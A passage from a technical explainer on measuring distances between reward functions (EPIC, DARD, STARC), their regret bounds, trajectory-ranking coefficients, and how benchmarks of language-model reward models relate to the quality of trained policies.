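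1. Replace each reward with its canonical form. Here, this means subtracting the prompt's mean.
2. Normalise the result, usually by dividing by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The result is a pseudometric, which is like an ordinary distance except that it can be zero between two different rewards. The methods differ mainly in what their canonical form removes and what information about the environment they require.

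### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their method Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The analyst chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, then draws two states S and S′ independently from the former and an action A from the latter. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

To see why this removes potential shaping, suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ whose average over the chosen states is m. The table shows how each term changes.

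| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The terms that shaping adds cancel in the canonical reward. The analyst then samples transitions from a coverage distribution, computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them, and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

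The EPIC distance between two rewards doesn't change under potential shaping, positive rescaling or added constants, but it can change under successor redistribution. Computing it requires no transition probabilities, because it evaluates the rewards on moves between arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible moves. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. In one of their examples, two rewards on a small grid have the same best policy if the agent always moves as intended, but if it sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth taking a longer route to avoid a cliff. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27, a difference that comparing policies trained without slipping would not reveal.

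Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on rewards learned for a maze where a point must get around a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true one using transitions from random actions. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured their return under the true reward.

| Training reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
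|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even in the altered maze.

### DARD

A learned reward can be badly wrong on impossible moves, because its training data contain none. If a home robot's reward model has to score a jump across the room, the answer is arbitrary, and EPIC's averages include many such answers. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses the canonical form

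R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that the learner could reach from s in one move, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The shaping terms cancel as they do in EPIC, but nearly all the moves are realistic. Only the move from S′ to S″ may be slightly unrealistic, because S″ follows s′ and not S′. The last step is the same as EPIC's.

Like EPIC, DARD ignores shaping and positive scale, but it needs a model of the transitions. It also assumes that the transitions will stay much the same when the reward is used.

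Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm, again with transitions from random actions. A reward learned from labels led to a return of 82.3, and one learned from preferences led to 32.8. The EPIC distance to the true reward was nevertheless smaller for the reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for the one learned from labels (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. In a second environment, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, a nearly perfect learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 and a DARD distance of 0.03. Learning the transition model from data did not change the ranking of the rewards.

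DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as when a robot acts in very short time steps. The canonical form then subtracts almost everything except the noise in the reward model. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses another difficulty, that samples may cover only a few of the possible transitions.

### Regret and STARC

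A distance between reward functions is useful if it bounds regret, the loss from training on the wrong one. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the learned one, and J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each. If training replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ for which J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), the regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂).

For the delivery robot, let R₁ be the original reward and R₂ the same reward plus a bonus of 8.5 for parking. The same policy is best under both, so a learner that finds it has no regret. But a robot that chooses between the two roads by tossing a coin gets 8.5 under either reward, and parking also gets 8.5 under R₂. Training on R₂ could therefore replace the coin toss with parking, which has a true return of 0. The regret is 8.5, or 94% of the gap of 9 between the best and worst policies.

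*STARC: Standardised Reward Comparison* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with bounds on the worst-case regret. The analyst converts each reward function to a canonical form that removes both potential shaping and successor redistribution, such as the advantage under a fixed policy. The analyst then divides each canonical form by its size and measures the distance between the two results. The table does this for the robot's rewards, using the advantages of the long road, the short road and parking under a policy that picks each equally often. Size and distance are both the square root of a sum of squares.

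| Reward | Expected returns | Advantages | After normalisation | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 0 | 3.33, 2.33, −5.67 | 0.48, 0.33, −0.81 | 0 |
| All rewards doubled | 18, 16, 0 | 6.67, 4.67, −11.33 | 0.48, 0.33, −0.81 | 0 |
| Fee of 20 on the first decision | −11, −12, −20 | 3.33, 2.33, −5.67 | 0.48, 0.33, −0.81 | 0 |
| Bonus of 8.5 for parking | 9, 8, 8.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 1.34 |

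Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. The largest possible distance here is 2, for reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders.

They also prove an upper bound. In any given environment, there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

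The lower bound is that, for some positive constant L, at least one such pair of policies has a regret of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Together, the two bounds mean that worst-case regret is small if and only if the distance is small. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds differ by at most a constant factor, so no other distance can track worst-case regret much better. The constants still matter in practice, because a distance of 0.1 guarantees little if the upper bound's constant U is 50.

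### Why EPIC lacks these bounds

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for EPIC, but it covers only optimal policies and is proportional to the overall size of the reward, not to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A term that the learner can't influence can make the reward very large even when that gap is tiny.

Suppose a robot makes a delivery every day and it rains on half the days, whatever the robot does. A large part of its reward depends on the weather on arrival, and a small part depends on the road it took. The table compares three such rewards.

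| Reward | Better road | EPIC distance from the top row | STARC distance from the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for rain, −100 for dry, 1 for the long road | Long | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for rain, −100 for dry, 1 for the short road | Short | 0.005 | 2 |
| −100 for rain, 100 for dry, 1 for the long road | Long | 1.00 | 0 |

EPIC rates two rewards with opposite incentives as almost identical, and two with the same incentives as opposites. The weather part depends only on the outcome, like a forecaster's rain bonus, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. With γ = 0.9, EPIC's bound on the regret between the top two rewards is at least 80, but no policy can lose more than 10 in total.

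Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither an upper nor a lower bound of the kind STARC has. They also show that DARD has no lower bound in some environments, because rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it. They found no proof of an upper bound for DARD.

EPIC was meant for a different question, though. If the robot might one day control the weather, the 200 points between rain and dry would matter far more than the choice of road, so EPIC's numbers would be sensible. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If every action leads to the same random next state and the reward depends only on states, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the transition probabilities, which the analyst must be able to sample from, even if they don't know them.

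Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with regret, here counting only optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures size the same way. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

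In large environments, analysts have to estimate the distance from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, so they could be used to rank rewards but not to apply the regret bound.

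### Comparing rankings of trajectories

These distances need a second reward to compare with, and outside test tasks there is often only a person's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories (the courses that episodes take) with the ranking by return. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

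(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

In one example, a self-driving car gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would not. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function matches most people's ranking on the other five. The coefficient is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

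Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Neither does potential shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. This condition is needed for the same reason that scores on different prompts aren't comparable. The analyst doesn't need to know the transition probabilities if the person ranks single trajectories. But any other change that keeps the chosen items in order also leaves the coefficient the same. For example, it wouldn't detect the earlier change in the value of the robot's short road from 8 to 1 unless the person also ranked some random policies, as in the car example.

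Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a grid world, given an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder follow-up, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% if they hadn't (p = 0.042). The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because one group had six practitioners and the other had five.

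### What reward-model benchmarks ignore

For language models, reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by having the reward model pick out one good response from four. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) applies the benchmark to language models that judge responses.

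Ties, one of the six areas, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If two right answers score 3 and 2 and a wrong one scores 0.5, the gap of 1.5 is larger than the spread of 1. Cubing the scores gives 27, 8 and 0.125, which keeps their order but makes the spread larger than the gap.

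We can work out from these definitions which changes to a reward model each measure ignores.

| Measure | A different offset for each prompt | One positive scale factor | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| RewardBench 2, best of four | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
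| Correlation of raw scores | Detects | Ignores | Detects |
| Correlation after subtracting each prompt's mean | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |

A good measure ignores differences that don't affect the intended use, and only those. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits best-of-N sampling, where a system keeps the highest-scoring of N responses. It doesn't suit training with a drift penalty, where the gaps between scores also matter. Raw correlation counts offsets that affect neither use.

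### Do the benchmarks predict the trained model?

Malik and colleagues' results fit this difference. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues also trained a language model with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different base model than the policy. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models,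 higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate, but the initial policy-gradient update is 50 times as large with the first model. The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. It is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. A 2,500-fold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time about 14 times as long.

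The theorem is about the plain training objective. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the difference in this example.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated one strong reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several others, all put on the same scale. One was a copy of the true reward with the responses' scores moved closer together, which kept its accuracy at 100% but reduced its variance from 0.26 to 0.11. Training on this copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. Early in training, one imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

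After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately squeezed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In another experiment, training on the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score but not in true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

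Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's typical responses may give nearly equal scores to a stronger policy's. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

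### When a small distance misleads

A STARC distance applies only to the transition probabilities used to compute it. For the machine that an operator can run carefully or fast, the distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 in training but 2, the maximum, once the machine has aged. A developer who expects the probabilities to change should compute the distance with the new ones, if they can be estimated.

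Averages over samples can also miss rare errors. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true maze reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. But policies trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward itself. When the samples combined random actions with an expert's, they included the spot more often and the distance rose to 0.40.

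Selection has a similar effect on language models. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except for one in every thousand, which is bad but gets the top score. The model still ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of 16 responses picks a bad one 1.6% of the time, but a system that keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 does so 63% of the time.

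Testers can look for such errors by varying the test data. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, changes of format and other disturbances to preference pairs, then tests whether the reward model's confidence in the better response falls. If the gap between two scores shrinks from 2 to 0.5, accuracy stays the same but the Bradley–Terry probability drops from 88% to 62%. Unlike accuracy, this probability depends on the scale of the scores.

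Testers can also test a reward model on responses from the policy being trained. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on such responses but 59% accurate on the policy's own. The policy's responses change during training, so an accuracy measured at the start may not hold later.
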